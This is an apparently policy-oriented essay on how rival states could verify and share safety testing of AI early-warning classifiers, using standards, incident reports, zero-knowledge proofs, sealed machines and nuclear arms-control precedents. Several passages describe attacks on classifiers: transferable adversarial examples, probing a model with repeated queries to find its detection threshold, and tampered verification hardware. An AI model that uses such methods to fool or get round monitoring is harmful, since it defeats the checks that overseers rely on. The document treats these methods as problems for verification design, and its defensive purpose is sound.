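*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a workshop run by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, suggests that states could share how they make sure a system is safe without giving details of the system itself. A government could publish its baseline tests or its minimum standards. It would reveal less by naming the people who must approve a worrying capability, and it could also define which capabilities need that approval. These last two disclosures are easy to make but offer little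 reassurance, because a rival could know which general approved a classifier without knowing whether anyone tested it on sunlit cloud.

Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperating on written protocols less risky than sharing infrastructure or running joint evaluations, because protocols mostly record what everyone already knows. They add that very detailed protocols on national security could still expose sensitive information, and that states and companies have used standard-setting to further their own interests. In nuclear warning, a state whose satellites take images more often than its rival's might want a standard that counts false alarms per image, because its system would look safer than the rival's even if both had the same number of false alarms a day.

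States could share blank documentation templates without exposing capabilities. A template might include fields for where the data came from, who labelled them, and whether the training and test sets came from the same simulator. Each state would fill in the template and keep its answers private. This could improve a state's own testing, since an officer who has to record that both sets came from the same simulator may ask why.

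AI companies publish completed forms called system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Shoker and colleagues (2023) suggest that cards for defence models should also cover the risk of people relying on them too much. A completed card for a warning system would list its blind spots. Outsiders would also struggle to check the card, and the workshop paper notes that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their models can do.

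A severity scale is safe for a different reason. It can rank accidents by their consequences without mentioning their causes, as the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale does for civil nuclear accidents. An invented scale for warning systems might have four levels:

1. The crew on shift rejects a false report.
2. The report reaches a conference of senior officers.
3. Forces change their readiness.
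4. Officers brief the head of state on a possible attack.

The false alarm of 3 June 1980 would rank at level 3 because bomber crews started their engines. Rivals may be able to observe such a change in readiness themselves, so they would learn little about the sensors from the ranking.

### When does a standard become a capability?

Criteria for how much testing is enough are harder to judge, because they often contain numbers. For example, a government could publish how long a system must run in shadow operation without a false alarm before deployment, which is a standard. Publishing the share of launches of a given type that the system detects would reveal a capability.

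Suppose the government fills in the second statement with hypothetical detection rates of 99% for missiles from silos, 95% for those from submarines and 85% for those from small mobile launchers. An attacker would then know to choose a small mobile launcher, and that a single missile from it has a 15% chance of going unseen. The chance that ten such missiles all go unseen is about 6 in a billion if the misses are independent, though they would not be if all ten rose through the same cloud. The figures would therefore be most useful for a small surprise attack, such as one aimed at a country's leaders.

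The first statement, without a number, reveals almost nothing. Now suppose the government says the period is 1,000 days. A rival can work out several things from that:

- The state presumably expects its systems to pass. For an 80% chance of 1,000 days without a false alarm, a system's true rate must be at most about 1 in 4,500 a day.
- Once the system enters service, the rival knows that it passed. By the rule of three, its rate is probably below 3 in 1,000 a day, or about one false alarm a year.
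- If every retrained model has to start again, the state can replace its model only about every two years and nine months. A rival that finds a blind spot can expect it to last at least that long, unless the state makes exceptions for urgent repairs.

The timetable is probably the worst of these leaks, because an attacker could plan around it.

A rival would also learn little about the alarm threshold from the published time between false alarms that it could not have guessed. For example, a satellite that measures a million pixels every ten seconds takes 8.64 billion readings a day. If all its false alarms come from random noise that follows a bell curve, the threshold must be about 7.3 times the standard deviation of the noise to have one false alarm in 1,000 days. The figure is 7.0 for one false alarm in 100 days and 7.6 for one in 10,000 days. Real thresholds also have to allow for sunlight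 and fires, which this calculation leaves out.

The state can reveal less by publishing a minimum, such as "at least 100 days", and testing for longer in private. This makes the public promise weaker, since 100 days without a false alarm show only that false alarms come less than about once a month. The state could also publish broad bands, like the safety-integrity levels that Shoker and colleagues (2023) mention. In the civil standard IEC 61508, the strictest level allows a safety system that rarely has to act to fail between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the times it is needed, so a reader learns the failure rate only to within a factor of ten.

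The standard also needs a rule about missed attacks, since a program that never raised an alarm would pass any period of shadow operation. But a rule such as "the system must detect at least 95% of test launches" is close to a capability statement, because once the system enters service, everyone knows that it met the requirement.

In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) favour sharing evaluation results before methods. Even allies sometimes hesitate to exchange information that might reveal how a military system works, and evaluation results show what a model can do but reveal less about how it was built. Shoker and colleagues would wait until the parties trust one another to share questionnaires about data sets and the prompts used to probe a model.

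Sharing results before methods suits language models, whose developers most want to protect their methods. It could also suit some decision-support systems, because a rival gains little from learning that a briefing tool omits a launch notice in 1 of 1,000 invented cases. For early warning, methods should come first, because the detection rate is one of the main secrets, while much of the testing method is already in public manuals.

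### Reports of past false alarms

A good report of a false alarm may be more useful to another state than a standard, because that state's testers can look for the same fault. After NORAD's false alarms of June 1980, for example, any other country that tested its lines with realistic attack messages could have changed the message format before having a false alarm of its own.

The risk of publishing details of a fault depends on its cause. Once NORAD had changed its message format, the Soviet Union could not exploit the knowledge that a chip had failed. If a learned classifier mistakes one kind of cloud for a launch, engineers can retrain it with more pictures of that cloud, but they can't read the model to confirm that the fault is gone. Publishing the details could therefore help a rival provoke the same error, even after retraining. A state could share details of faults in equipment and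 procedure once it had repaired them, but describe classifier faults only by category, such as "sunlight on cloud".

A useful report could be short, giving the category of the cause, how far up the chain the alarm went, which check exposed the error, and what the state changed afterwards. It could leave out the sensor records. It should say only roughly how long staff took to recognise the error, because an exact figure would show a rival how long it could keep them confused.

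Lessons about human behaviour can be shared with even less risk. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. According to Shoker and colleagues (2023), the commander of a nearby US ship had correctly concluded that the aircraft was civilian but did not tell the *Vincennes*, because he trusted its identification system more than his own judgement. Any warning centre could use this case in training, and sharing it reveals nothing about a radar's range.

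The number of reports a state shares can also mislead its rivals. If one state reports forty false alarms a year and another reports two, the first may have more sensitive equipment, worse equipment or officers who report more honestly. Rivals would draw conclusions anyway, and a state that expected this might stop reporting. To avoid this, each state could share a fixed number of reports a year, chosen for what others could learn from them.

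The 2023 workshop paper notes that other industries encourage reporting by removing names or giving the reports to a trusted third party. These methods would work poorly for nuclear command systems. Only the United States, Russia and China have early-warning satellites, so a report that a satellite had falsely detected a launch could come from only three countries. The workshop participants also did not settle what would count as an incident, why a party would take part, or how to ensure that the reports were accurate.

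Shoker and colleagues (2024) see another benefit. If a state has already disclosed a weakness, others may be more likely to believe it when it blames an incident on that weakness. In nuclear warning, this benefit depends on disclosing the fault before it is repaired, because a repaired fault cannot explain a later incident. But a state planning a provocation could also announce a fault beforehand to use as an excuse. Disclosure after repair therefore seems safer, even though it loses much of this benefit.

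### Launches that anyone can watch

Public benchmark data would give testers in different countries the same cases to work on. Civil weather satellites already provide some of this data. The *rocket launch* archive from CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, has satellite images of launches up to the Artemis II Moon mission of 1 April 2026. CIMSS's *Satellite signatures of the GOES-U launch, from both GOES-16 and GOES-18* shows a Falcon Heavy launch of 25 June 2024 as seen by two satellites.

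A military classifier probably could not use these launch images directly, because the satellite that supplies its data has different pixels, wavelengths and timing. But states could use the images to compare their simulators, by each simulating the same launch and publishing how far the simulated brightness differed from the recording. This would reveal some of their skill at simulation but nothing about their military sensors.

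A public benchmark also can't replace a secret independent test set, because developers may train on public data, on purpose or by accident.

Data from military sensors would be more useful for warning, and the US military has released some before. The US Department of Defense has tracked nearly 1,000 fireballs (very bright meteors) since 1988, according to Western University's *U.S. Space Force releases data on bright fireballs*. For years it published only basic information about them. JPL's *US Space Force Releases Decades of Bolide Data to NASA* describes a later agreement between NASA and the Space Force to release decades of light curves, which show how a fireball's brightness changed as it crossed the atmosphere.

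The JPL page attributes the data to "U.S. government sensors" without naming them. The space journalist Leonard David illustrated his account of the release with a picture of one of the Space Force's early-warning satellites. If those satellites supplied some of the data, the release shows that a government can publish warning-sensor records of harmless events step by step, stopping when the next step looks too revealing.

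Even a list of harmless events can reveal how well the sensors work. The dimmest fireball on the list shows that they can detect fireballs at least that faint. A rival could also compare the list with ground camera recordings. If the cameras caught 50 bright fireballs and the list had only 30 of them, the rival might conclude that the sensors miss 40%. Withholding a few events at random would make this estimate less reliable, because the rival could not tell a missed fireball from a withheld one.

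Fireballs could still be useful for testing for false alarms. They are bright, sudden and harmless, so any state with a launch classifier would want to know whether the classifier mistakes them for missiles. They would be much less useful for testing for missed attacks, because a meteor falls and fades within seconds while a missile climbs for minutes.

### Recipes and simulators

Much of the general method for making synthetic launch data is already public. The parts that remain sensitive are mostly details, such as the settings for a particular satellite or missile.

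States could share their methods for simulating backgrounds and keep their methods for simulating missiles secret. Better simulated clouds, wildfires and gas flares would help a rival avoid false alarms, which is the purpose of the exchange. But a rival whose classifier handles clouds better could lower its alarm threshold and detect fainter missiles. Sharing a method would also reveal which backgrounds it can't simulate. If it can't simulate sunlight hitting high clouds at a low angle, for example, the state's classifier has probably never trained on that scene.

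A full simulator with real settings would expose a satellite's capabilities. An engineer could run it with fainter and fainter missiles until the simulated satellite stopped detecting them. But states could share some parts of a simulator separately. Bucknall and colleagues think that general software for running evaluations, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Safety Institute, probably does not expose sensitive information. A similar program for warning systems would load a set of scenes, run a classifier on them and count the errors in an agreed way. Each state would run it at home on its own secret scenes.

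States could also share a simplified simulator with an invented satellite and missile. Engineers from different countries could then practise on the same problem, though the simulator would not show whether anyone's real system works. To compare testers' skills without comparing their warning systems, one team could hide a fault in the simulated data, such as a repeated frame or a missing cloud, and see whether another team's test methods find it.

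The receiver would also have concerns, since few governments would run a rival's code on a network connected to nuclear command. To address the risk of backdoors in jointly developed verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. For a warning simulator, it may be simpler to share the equations and a set of reference results, so that each side could write its own program and check that it gave the same results.

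Export law would also restrict sharing. US rules on arms exports cover technical information as well as equipment, and according to the 2023 workshop paper, many AI laboratories avoid the problem by testing their models only on uncontrolled information. A realistic simulator of missile launches would probably need a licence, which the United States would normally refuse for China or Russia.

Signature libraries, which record how particular missiles look to a sensor, should mostly stay secret. A rival that saw a state's library would learn which of its own missiles were missing, and perhaps how the state had recorded the rest. A state could more safely share the signatures of its own space rockets, so that others would recognise them as harmless, but it would have to leave out rockets that use the same engines as its missiles.

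### What can a rival do with a similar model?

Recent research gives a reason to protect training data as well as models. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a learned classifier mislabel it. Changes designed to fool one model can sometimes fool another that the attacker has never seen.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested 60 models that detect faked images of faces. An altered image that fooled one model was more likely to fool another if the two had the same basic design, early training or training data. Sharing training data raised the success rate by about 19 percentage points for one of the two kinds of attack they tested.

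Keeping these details secret helped but was not enough. An attacker using a single substitute model succeeded on average 7% of the time with one kind of attack and 20% with the other. The rate rose to 64% when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if any suitable substitute had produced a version that worked. This excluded every substitute that shared the target's exact design or had seen all of its training data. The 64% is close to a worst case, since a real attacker would not know in advance which version would work.

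Revealing only whether a classifier has been trained to resist attacks can help an attacker. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine kinds of attack on 181 image classifiers, some of which had this protection. Attackers did better when they knew whether the target was protected and prepared accordingly. The right preparation made a difference of at least 25 percentage points on average against unprotected models, but only a few points against protected ones. A state with a protected classifier therefore gives away little by saying so, but refusing to answer might suggest that its classifier is unprotected.

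Both studies used ordinary digital images, which the researchers could change pixel by pixel. Fooling a missile-warning satellite would be much harder, because an attacker would have to change the infrared light that reaches it or get into its data. The results still support a rule that states in any exchange can test on shared data but should not train on it. If two rivals train on data from the same public launches, each knows part of the other's training data and can build a better substitute for the other's model.

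### What if everyone uses the same test?

States that adopt the same simulator or data set may end up with the same blind spots, even if nobody attacks them. Several studies have measured how often separate models make the same mistakes, but none tested warning systems.

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained different kinds of model on the same data. When the models predicted house prices, the errors of every pair were positively correlated. In a test with small photographs, two models of the kind commonly used for images made similar errors, but these had little in common with the errors of other kinds of model. Li and colleagues used small training sets and did not try to make the models accurate, so the size of the effect may differ in practice. Their results suggest that shared data matter less when developers choose different kinds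 of model, but two states looking for the best way to classify infrared images may well choose the same kind.

Language models, which could be used in decision support, also make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar designs and similar final training as possible causes.

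*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models and found that when any two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The agreement was stronger between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Rival states that use the best available models could therefore acquire similar faults in decision support without exchanging anything.

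Shared faults are especially dangerous between nuclear rivals. Suppose each of two states has a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. If their false alarms are independent, both will have one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If a tenth of each state's false alarms come from events that also trigger the other's system, both will have one on the same day about once in 27 years. Each state might then put its forces on alert and detect the other doing the same, which would seem to confirm the warning.

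The 27-year figure applies only if both states' satellites see the same event and both systems misread it. Whether a satellite sees sunlight glinting off a cloud depends on its position, so a glint would rarely mislead both systems at once. A fireball or an unusual rocket launch is more likely to mislead both. The figure also applies only if the shared material causes the fault that the systems have in common, and separate simulators built on the same published physics might have that fault anyway.

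Without any shared material, officials from different states could not compare test results, and two false-alarm rates that look identical might differ a thousandfold. More people would also check a shared simulator. If it did not include sunlit clouds, engineers from any participating state could report the omission, whereas the same fault might remain in a private simulator for decades.

Shared definitions, scoring rules and a modest set of common test cases provide most of the gain in comparability. States could share these while training on their own data and keeping a larger private test, since most of the risk comes from training on the same data or treating a pass on the common test as enough. Each state could also contribute cases to the common set, so that its gaps would not all come from one simulator.

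That would reduce the risk of shared blind spots, but it would not show whether any remained. To find out, two states would have to compare which cases each system got wrong. The comparison would expose both states' blind spots, unless a cryptographic method let them find the overlap without showing each other their lists of errors.

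## Could a state prove its test results without revealing the system?

Cryptography could also help with the simpler problem of backing up a state's claims about its own tests. A state could easily announce that it had tested its warning classifier thoroughly even if it had skipped the tests. Satellite images can show a rival's missile silos, but not whether anyone has tested its software. Customers of AI companies are in a similar position. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, point out that when a developer keeps its model's weights (the numbers set by training) private, outsiders must take its test scores at face value.

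Suppose a state has a classifier that judges whether a launch is part of an attack. The state claims that the classifier raised no alarm on an agreed set of 10,000 recordings of harmless launches, such as space rockets and announced missile tests. A rival state can't check this by asking for the answers, because the right answer is always "no alarm" and the owner could supply it without running a classifier. The rival needs evidence that one particular model produced the answers, but the owner wants to keep that model secret.

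A program that never raised an alarm would also pass, so a useful test would include some simulated attacks. The owner could then prove, for example, that its classifier caught at least half of them, without giving the exact share.

### Fixing the model, then proving the result

The first technique begins with a cryptographic commitment. The owner combines the model's weights with a long random number and runs them through a hash function, a standard formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. The owner then sends the string to the rival. Nobody can feasibly work out the weights from the string. Nor can anyone feasibly find a second model that produces the same string, so the owner cannot swap models later.

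The owner should commit to the model before learning which recordings the test will use, or it could train the model on them until it passed. The two sides could then draw the 10,000 recordings at random from a much larger pool. To keep the draw fair, each side picks a secret number and sends the other a commitment to it. They then reveal both numbers and use the sum to make the draw.

Next the owner runs the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. Here the statement is that the model with this fingerprint raised no alarm on these recordings. Software turns the classifier's arithmetic into equations between whole numbers, many of which involve very long sums. A method called sumcheck lets the rival check a long sum without adding it up.

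In a small example, the owner claims that h(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy sums to 11 over all four combinations of x = 0 or 1 and y = 0 or 1.

1. The owner adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, q(x) = 2 + 7x. The rival checks that q(0) + q(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The rival picks a random value, say x = 5, which gives q(5) = 37. The owner sends h(5, y) = 11 + 15y. The rival checks that the values for y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 37, and they do, since 11 + 26 = 37.
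3. The rival picks another random value, say y = 4, which gives 11 + 60 = 71. The owner must now show, from the data it committed to at the start, that h(5, 4) really is 71.

If the owner had claimed 12, it would have had to send a false line in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the rival's random value would almost certainly expose the difference by the final check. Real proofs draw random values from such a large range that a cheat has almost no chance of passing, and they add random masks to hide the values the owner sends. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, so a billion terms take about 30.

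Some proof systems also need a secret number at the start, and anyone who knew it could forge proofs. As *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describes, several parties usually generate the number together so that nobody can recover it as long as one of them is honest. A rival would want to take part, because it would then have to trust only itself.

The proofs can still leak information. South and colleagues point out that a simple bundle of 10,000 proofs shows the model's output for every case. If the outputs are confidence scores, the rival learns how close each harmless launch came to causing an alarm. The owner can avoid this with a further proof that adds up the results and reveals only the total.

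Most proofs also reveal the classifier's design, such as the number and type of its layers. This helps attackers, who can fool a model more easily after practising on another of the same design. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that hides the design too, with little extra computing.

The recordings may be a bigger problem than the mathematics. The rival has to see them to agree that they are fair, and because a classifier needs images matched to its own satellite, the owner would be showing its rival thousands of images from a warning satellite. The owner could convert civilian images instead, but the rival would need to read the conversion program to check that it did not erase anything suspicious, and the program would contain the satellite's settings.

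### What the proofs cost

Proving that a calculation was done correctly takes far longer than doing it. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) timed GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a 192-core server. The model took 0.095 seconds to process a short text, and an earlier proof system took 147.7 seconds to prove the result. Splitting the network into twelve parts and proving them in parallel cut this to 30.6 seconds, still about 320 times as long as running the model. Checking a proof is quick, taking less than 3 milliseconds for their image classifiers.

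The table below combines their results with a figure from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) and the results of Chen and colleagues, who used a 64-thread server. The times for the two largest models come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and from Xia and colleagues. The last column assumes one machine produces 10,000 proofs one after another. The machines and proof systems differ, so only large differences are meaningful.

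| Model | Parameters | Input | One proof | 10,000 proofs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, image classifier | 15 million | Small picture | 2.2 seconds | 6 hours | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| VGG16, image classifier | 15 million | Small picture | 20.6 seconds | 57 hours | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, image classifier | 26 million | 224 × 224 pixels | 1.7 hours | 2 years | Chen and colleagues |
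| RetinaNet, object detector | 34 million | 800 × 800 pixels | 15 hours | 17 years | Chen and colleagues |
| 3D-UNet, for medical scans | 19 million | 128 × 128 × 128 points | 6.6 days | 180 years | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 2, language model | 7 billion | Text | 6.5 minutes | 45 days | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Language model | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens (word pieces) | 13 minutes | 93 days | Xia and colleagues |

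For models that process images, the size of the input can affect proof time more than the number of parameters does. 3D-UNet has fewer parameters than ResNet-50, but its proof took 90 times as long. Its input has about 2.1 million values, compared with 150,000 for ResNet-50.

A state could probably prove the test results of a modest-sized warning classifier. No state has published the size of its classifier, but suppose it examines a patch of 32 × 32 pixels around a hot spot in 30 successive images. That is about 31,000 values, a fifth of ResNet-50's input. If each proof took ten minutes, 10,000 proofs would take 69 days on one machine or a week on ten. Proofs would probably take too long for a classifier that processed whole satellite images of a million pixels each, since the 3D-UNet proof took nearly a week for a single input.

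The proof also covers a slightly different model from the original, because proof systems work with whole numbers and developers have to round the weights and intermediate values. In tests by Chen and colleagues, rounding lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.46% to 76.04%. A state should therefore deploy the rounded version, since the two versions could label a launch close to the alarm threshold differently.

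For decision-support software that writes text, the time needed to prove a result depends on the length of the answer. *Toward Web 4.0* gives 150 seconds per token for a language model with 8 billion parameters, so proving a 500-token briefing would take about 21 hours. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim to have proved 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the briefing would take about ten seconds, but the claim comes from the company's own blog and has not been peer reviewed.

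Researchers are also trying checks that need less computation and proofs that give stronger guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a system that commits to all of a model's intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The check takes 12 milliseconds, but it covers a small part of the calculation and shows the checker some of the weights, so repeated checks would gradually expose a secret classifier. *Certified but Private* (2026) proves guarantees about a network's behaviour, such as that slight changes to a picture will not change its label. Each proof took between 23 and 106 seconds for networks with only two or three layers of 20 units, so this method is much further from use on a real warning classifier.

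### A sealed computer that both sides have inspected

The two states could instead run the test on a computer that neither can secretly control. For the same 10,000 recordings, the procedure might look like this:

1. Engineers from both states agree on a simple machine with a small display and no network connection.
2. They build ten identical copies. Each side picks a few at random to take apart, and both put their seals on one of the rest.
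3. The owner loads its classifier, and the machine displays the classifier's fingerprint.
4. The rival loads the recordings.
5. The machine runs the classifier, displays the number of alarms and erases its memory.
6. The owner destroys the machine under the rival's observation, so that nobody can recover the classifier from it.

If each recording took a tenth of a second, the whole test would take 17 minutes, and the owner would not have to round its model's numbers.

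Commercial chips already offer something similar, called a trusted execution environment, which runs a program in a protected area out of reach of the rest of the computer and signs a statement of what it ran. Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast, but note that users must trust the chip's maker and the design of the protected area. China or Russia would be unlikely to accept a statement signed by an American chip, and the Pentagon would be no more willing to accept one signed by a Chinese chip. A purpose-built machine avoids relying on a single manufacturer, but both sides then have to check it for hidden faults. The owner will worry that the machine secretly stores the owner's classifier, and the rival will worry that a hidden switch makes the display show zero.

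The two sides should also agree on the recordings and limit the number of runs before the machine starts. A rival that could choose its own recordings and repeat the test freely could load simulated missiles of different brightness and see which ones set off an alarm. Even with 1,000 possible levels of brightness, ten yes-or-no answers would be enough to find the faintest missile that the classifier detects.

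### A neutral tester with a secret test set

A neutral body could hold the recordings and keep their contents secret from both sides. The classifier's owner could not then train on them, and the body could add awkward cases that a state testing its own system might prefer to leave out. The body would run the classifier on its 10,000 recordings and publish the result with a list of the kinds of event included.

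Normally, either the owner sends its classifier to the body or the body sends its recordings to the owner. If the body receives the classifier, its staff could copy one of the owner's most closely guarded programs. If the owner receives the recordings, it would know the test set after the first test, and the body would need a new one every time. At the current rate of space launches, replacing 10,000 recordings of separate launches would take decades. Running the test on a sealed machine would solve both problems, because the body could load its recordings and the owner its classifier without either seeing the other's.

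The recordings must still match the owner's satellite. The body's staff would probably have to visit the owner's archive and choose recordings there, which would tell them a lot about the sensor. Both states would need to trust the staff.

The nearest existing model for a neutral tester of warning systems is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews its record and that of an international network of 300 sensor stations that monitors for nuclear tests. Both records show that rival states can accept measurements from an international body. But *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the IAEA's confidentiality rules mostly protect commercial secrets, whereas a neutral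 tester would handle military ones.

Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. A neutral tester could likewise start with civilian models and public satellite images, where a leak would do little harm.

### What warhead inspectors have learned

Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but the warhead's radiation can reveal details of its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation, processes the data internally and shows only a yes-or-no result, often as a green or red light.

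Mayhew and colleagues describe two ways for the device to decide whether an object is genuine. It can check attributes, such as whether the radiation falls within the range expected of weapons-grade plutonium. If the range is too narrow, a pass reveals too much about the design, and if it is too wide, a fake can pass. It can also compare the object with a template, a set of measurements from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A test of a classifier resembles the attribute method, because the parties also have to choose a pass mark that is neither too revealing nor too easy to meet.

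In August 2000, US scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated such a device to Russian officials on a classified plutonium component in a closed container. Lights showed whether the component met each criterion, without displaying the measurements. The demonstration was part of work on the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA spent 1996 to 2002 looking for ways to verify surplus weapons material. The United Kingdom and Norway later built and tested simpler barriers, and in a 2009 exercise they used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium in a mock weapon. In 2016, researchers at Princeton University tested a zero-knowledge version that compared objects by passing neutrons through them. It distinguished between different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and two matching objects produced a result that revealed nothing about their shape.

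These trials showed that a yes-or-no device can work, at least with cooperative hosts. They did not test it against a state determined to cheat on a treaty. Mayhew and colleagues write that no such system has yet been used for real inspections. The parties to the Trilateral Initiative never settled how inspectors could be sure that the equipment was genuine and had not been tampered with. The initiative also lost political support.

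Two states testing a classifier on a sealed machine would face the same question about the equipment. Identifying the program would be easier than identifying a warhead, because a digital fingerprint either matches or does not, while radiation measurements vary and a clever fake might produce similar ones. But a state can replace a program in a few seconds, much faster than it could replace a warhead.

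### From the tested model to the warning centre

A fingerprint identifies a file, but a rival state can't see which file is running in the warning centre. For commercial models, South and colleagues suggest that a customer who receives an answer could demand proof that it came from the tested model. If 1% of answers came from a different model, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. A rival state receives no answers from the warning centre that it could challenge. A sealed monitor on the live system could check the fingerprint, but few commanders would allow equipment a rival had helped design near nuclear command.

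Baker's account of the IAEA gives another reason for caution, because the agency's earlier inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. A second classifier would be far easier to hide than a secret uranium plant. Retraining also changes the fingerprint, so an honest state would have to repeat the test after every update, and its rival would learn from each new fingerprint when the update had happened.

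Even with the right model in place, the proof covers only the calculation from recording to label. It would not have prevented the false alarm of November 1979, which arose later in the warning chain, and it does not show how closely the test recordings resemble a real attack.

The proof also does not cover the officers who read the label. A well-publicised proof could lead them to trust the classifier too much, unless their training explained how little of the warning chain the proof covered.

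## What happened when rivals shared nuclear safety knowledge before?

The United States has shared nuclear safety knowledge with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, several times while both sides kept their weapons and warning systems secret. Most of these exchanges produced something useful, but a permanent centre for sharing missile-warning data never opened, although the two presidents had signed the agreement.

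### Coded locks

SIPRI and Horowitz cite permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a model for sharing AI safety practices. On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy decided to fit the locks to all nuclear weapons that the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. His secret order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), went only to US officials.

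Histories give dates from the early 1960s to 1971 for when Washington told Moscow about the locks. Much of the disagreement probably comes from merging separate events. Kennedy's order did not inform the Soviet Union about the locks. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech that Soviet officials could read. Histories usually date a direct offer to the Soviet government to 1971, when the two sides were negotiating an agreement on accidental nuclear war. Sonnenfeldt's memo to Henry Kissinger, *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), indicates that those talks were nearly finished on 3 August. So 1971 is the best date for an official offer, though it seems to rest on later accounts rather than a published record of the conversation.

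According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement signed on 30 September 1971 committed each side to take whatever measures it considered necessary to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did not require them to exchange locks or designs.

The United States shared the general idea of locks on nuclear weapons but kept the detailed designs classified. The Soviet Union then developed a similar system. In the early 1970s American scientists helped France through "negative guidance", in which the French described their work and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. The Clinton administration refused a Chinese request in the early 1990s because it thought the information would reveal too much about American weapon design. After 2001 US officials considered offering the locks to Pakistan, but legal objections stopped them. Pakistani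 officials also feared that the Americans would build in a hidden switch to disable the weapons.

Testers could borrow the practice of negative guidance, in which one state would describe its test plan for a launch classifier and the other would say only whether the plan left out something important. Even those answers would reveal a little, because a tester who says "you have forgotten low sun" has probably had trouble with low sun. A lock is easier to share than a test method because it doesn't make a weapon more effective.

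### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but US officials doubted that distant seismic readings could show whether the Soviet Union was complying. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side let the other measure one of its explosions, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

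Engineers buried a cable near each bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and instruments at the surface recorded how quickly it shortened. A faster shock wave meant a larger explosion. But the cable also picked up the bomb's electromagnetic pulse, which could reveal sensitive information.

Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist, recalled in Hecker's *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023) that his side struggled at first to explain its worry without giving away the secret it wanted to protect. The two teams then agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of the pulse, which was not needed to measure the size of the explosion.

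AI testers would have the same difficulty. A state that asked to leave low winter sun out of a joint test would be hinting that its system handles those conditions poorly. The 1988 solution suggests that both sides could first agree on the one number they need, such as a count of false alarms, and remove everything else from the output, so that neither has to say what is sensitive.

The governments signed a new verification protocol in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. Rodion Voznyuk, another Russian weapons scientist, had expected the experiment to be a one-off whose importance would fade, but it gave several people their first experience of working with the other side. Avrorin later led the Russian group at the first meeting on warhead safety in 1993, where he met Paul White of Los Alamos, who had taken part in the Geneva negotiations for the experiment.

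### Ten years of talks on warhead safety

Russia had to move and dismantle thousands of warheads after the Soviet Union broke up. In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked for a private talk about dismantlement, and Rady Ilkaev, one of their leaders, said any cooperation would need careful management. White reported the request to Washington, which was slow to reply.

The American and Russian weapons laboratories began with subjects that needed no new treaty. David Nokes of Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, proposed workshops on safety methods that would avoid anything specific to weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Symposia* describes the four that followed in 1993 and 1994, on risk assessment, transport containers, hazardous materials and high explosives. More than 170 experts attended the first, at Snezhinsk in the Urals. At a planning meeting,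 the two sides had decided they needed a glossary, as American and Chinese experts on military AI did a quarter of a century later.

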